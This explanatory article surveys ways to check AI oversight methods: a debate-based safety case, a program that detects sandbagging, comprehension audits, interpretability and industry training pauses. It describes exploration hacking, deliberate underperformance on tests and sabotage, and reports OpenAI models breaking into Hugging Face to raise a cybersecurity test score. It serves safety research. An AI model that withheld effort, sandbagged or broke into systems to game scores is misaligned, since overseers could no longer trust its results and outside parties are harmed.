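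| Both debaters have learned to play almost as well as possible | A proof that such players can exist with realistic computing power, and signs that more training brings little improvement | A way to show that the models are not avoiding better strategies on purpose |
| Debaters who play this well are rarely wrong | A proof that debate gives nearly the same answers as examining every possible argument, and trial debates to measure human error | Evidence that small errors leave the answers unchanged, and a standard for how much human error is too much |
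| The agent does not get worse in use | Continued training through debate | Little, if a few errors cannot do serious harm |
| A few errors cannot do serious harm | An analysis of how many bad actions sabotage would take | Assurance that separate runs cannot coordinate, and that subtle errors do not add up |

The gap in the first row is called *exploration hacking*. Suppose a debater knows an excellent counterargument but never uses it, because it doesn't want training to reinforce that strategy. Its score levels off, just as it would if the debater had learned to play well. One proposed check is to freeze one debater and keep training its opponent against it. If the frozen debater's reward barely falls, it was probably already playing close to its best. Buhl and colleagues call exploration hacking a major gap and think it is the main reason training might stop short, but they describe that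 view as "mostly a hunch" and leave the space for evidence blank.

They leave another blank in the second row, for evidence of stability. Later proofs, including the one by Li and colleagues, strengthen the second claim, but they assume stable arguments and don't show how many real research questions have such arguments. Buhl and colleagues expect accurate human judgement to be among the hardest parts of the case.

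A low average error rate isn't enough to support the fourth claim. Suppose sabotage takes ten bad actions in a run, the agent takes 200 actions per run, and 1% of its actions are bad. If the bad actions are independent, ten or more occur in about one run in 25,000. But an agent that takes no bad actions for 19 runs and 40 in the next also averages 1%. The company therefore needs a limit on errors within each run.

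Buhl and colleagues conclude that their argument "is not strong with current techniques". It also applies only where a small number of mistakes can't cause a disaster, a condition they say the most dangerous superhuman systems probably won't meet. The sketch is still useful to a developer choosing a method because it lists what they would need to find out before relying on debate.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises this line of work for departing from practice in other safety-critical industries. Engineers in those industries use a safety case throughout a system's life to reduce hazards, while AI researchers tend to write one to justify a finished system at deployment. The timing matters because developers choose and use an oversight method before the model is finished.

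### Checks that do not rely on the oversight method

Developers can also examine a model, or the people building it, with tools that weren't used in training. This check works best if developers don't tune their oversight method to pass it.

In *Foundation Models for Oversight*, Steinhardt (2026) describes a plan by the research organisation Transluce to train a model that answers questions about other models. Training would start with many experiments on the model under study, continue with oversight tasks that have verified answers, and finish with questions in ordinary language.

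The plan requires each question to be written as a short computer program. One such program tests whether a model sandbags, meaning that it deliberately does badly when it thinks it is being tested. The program gives the model a set of tasks twice, once with the label "SAFETY EVAL", and another model rates the answers from 0 to 10. If the average is more than 1.5 points higher without the label, the program reports sandbagging. The oversight model learns to predict which kinds of task produce this result.

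Steinhardt argues that the training data can never be wrong, because running the program gives the right answer for training. That is true of the program's output, but the output may not answer the original question. If the model that does the rating in the example cannot tell a superhuman answer from a merely good one, it gives both a 10 and misses the sandbagging. The plan also depends on Steinhardt's hypothesis that people can express any well-defined oversight question as such a program. Transluce intends to scale up in stages and check at each one whether the approach is on track.

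*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* proposes testing how well developers understand their work. Independent auditors pick a piece of research, such as a change to a training recipe, and spend up to 90 minutes questioning the people responsible for it. The developers may use AI to find and display their work, but not to answer questions. If they don't understand an important part, they fail, and the company must pause any release that depends on the work until they fix the problem.

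The number of audits can be small if poor understanding is common. If a share $f$ of projects would fail, the chance that $n$ random audits find at least one failure is

$$1 - (1-f)^n$$

When a quarter of projects would fail, 17 audits find a failure with 99% probability. When only 5% would, it takes 90.

Some evidence suggests that people are paying less attention. In a large sample of open-source AI projects, reviewers made fewer comments per thousand lines of code in June 2026 than in early 2024. The rate had fallen to 36% of its earlier level for code with traces of AI use, and to 46% for other code. Fewer comments don't prove poorer understanding, and the trend may be different for code written inside companies. Nobody has yet tried the audits at a leading developer.

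A team could pass even a perfect audit with an unsound oversight method, as long as it described the method in detail and explained every experiment behind the choice. The auditors do not expect anyone to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour, because the field doesn't understand them. The audits would be better at catching a method that AI agents had changed without anyone understanding the change.

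Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, could provide more direct evidence. Suppose two oversight methods produce models whose answers look equally good, but a tool shows that one model internally represents some of its answers as false. The developer would have a reason to distrust the method that produced it, even if nobody could find an error in the answers.

*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes how Neel Nanda's team turned towards tasks on today's models where researchers can test whether interpretability tools work. This should produce better tools, but developers would still have to judge whether those tools will keep working on much stronger models.

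### Time for slower methods

Even if a developer knew which method was sound, it might be too slow to use in a race. Irving suggests a temporary pause, which would leave room for methods two to ten times slower.

If a stage of training normally takes six weeks, a method that takes twice as long adds six weeks, and one that takes ten times as long adds more than a year. More computing power might shorten this, but a brief pause would usually allow time only for slowdowns near the low end of Irving's range.

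In July 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's account of a pause in training. The pause followed a break-in by OpenAI's models at the AI platform Hugging Face while they were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. The delay did not follow an incident. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that more than 100 technical staff moved from work such as reinforcement learning to alignment and other projects. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later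 ones, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026).

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei, who calls the delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

But six weeks can do a company a lot of commercial harm while barely changing when dangerous systems arrive. The safety benefit depends largely on what the reassigned staff achieve. A hundred people working for six weeks do more than 11 years of one person's work, and some of that time could go into testing oversight methods.

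Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, had already made a similar point to Fortune (2026). He called the earlier slowdowns a good first step, but said that companies needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and had to use the extra time to put serious preventive controls in place. Irving goes further and wants governments to coordinate a longer slowdown across several countries. He said in August that company heads were only interested in slowing down together, though he thought that one company acting alone might bring the others closer to an agreement, an idea that Anthropic's actions now test.
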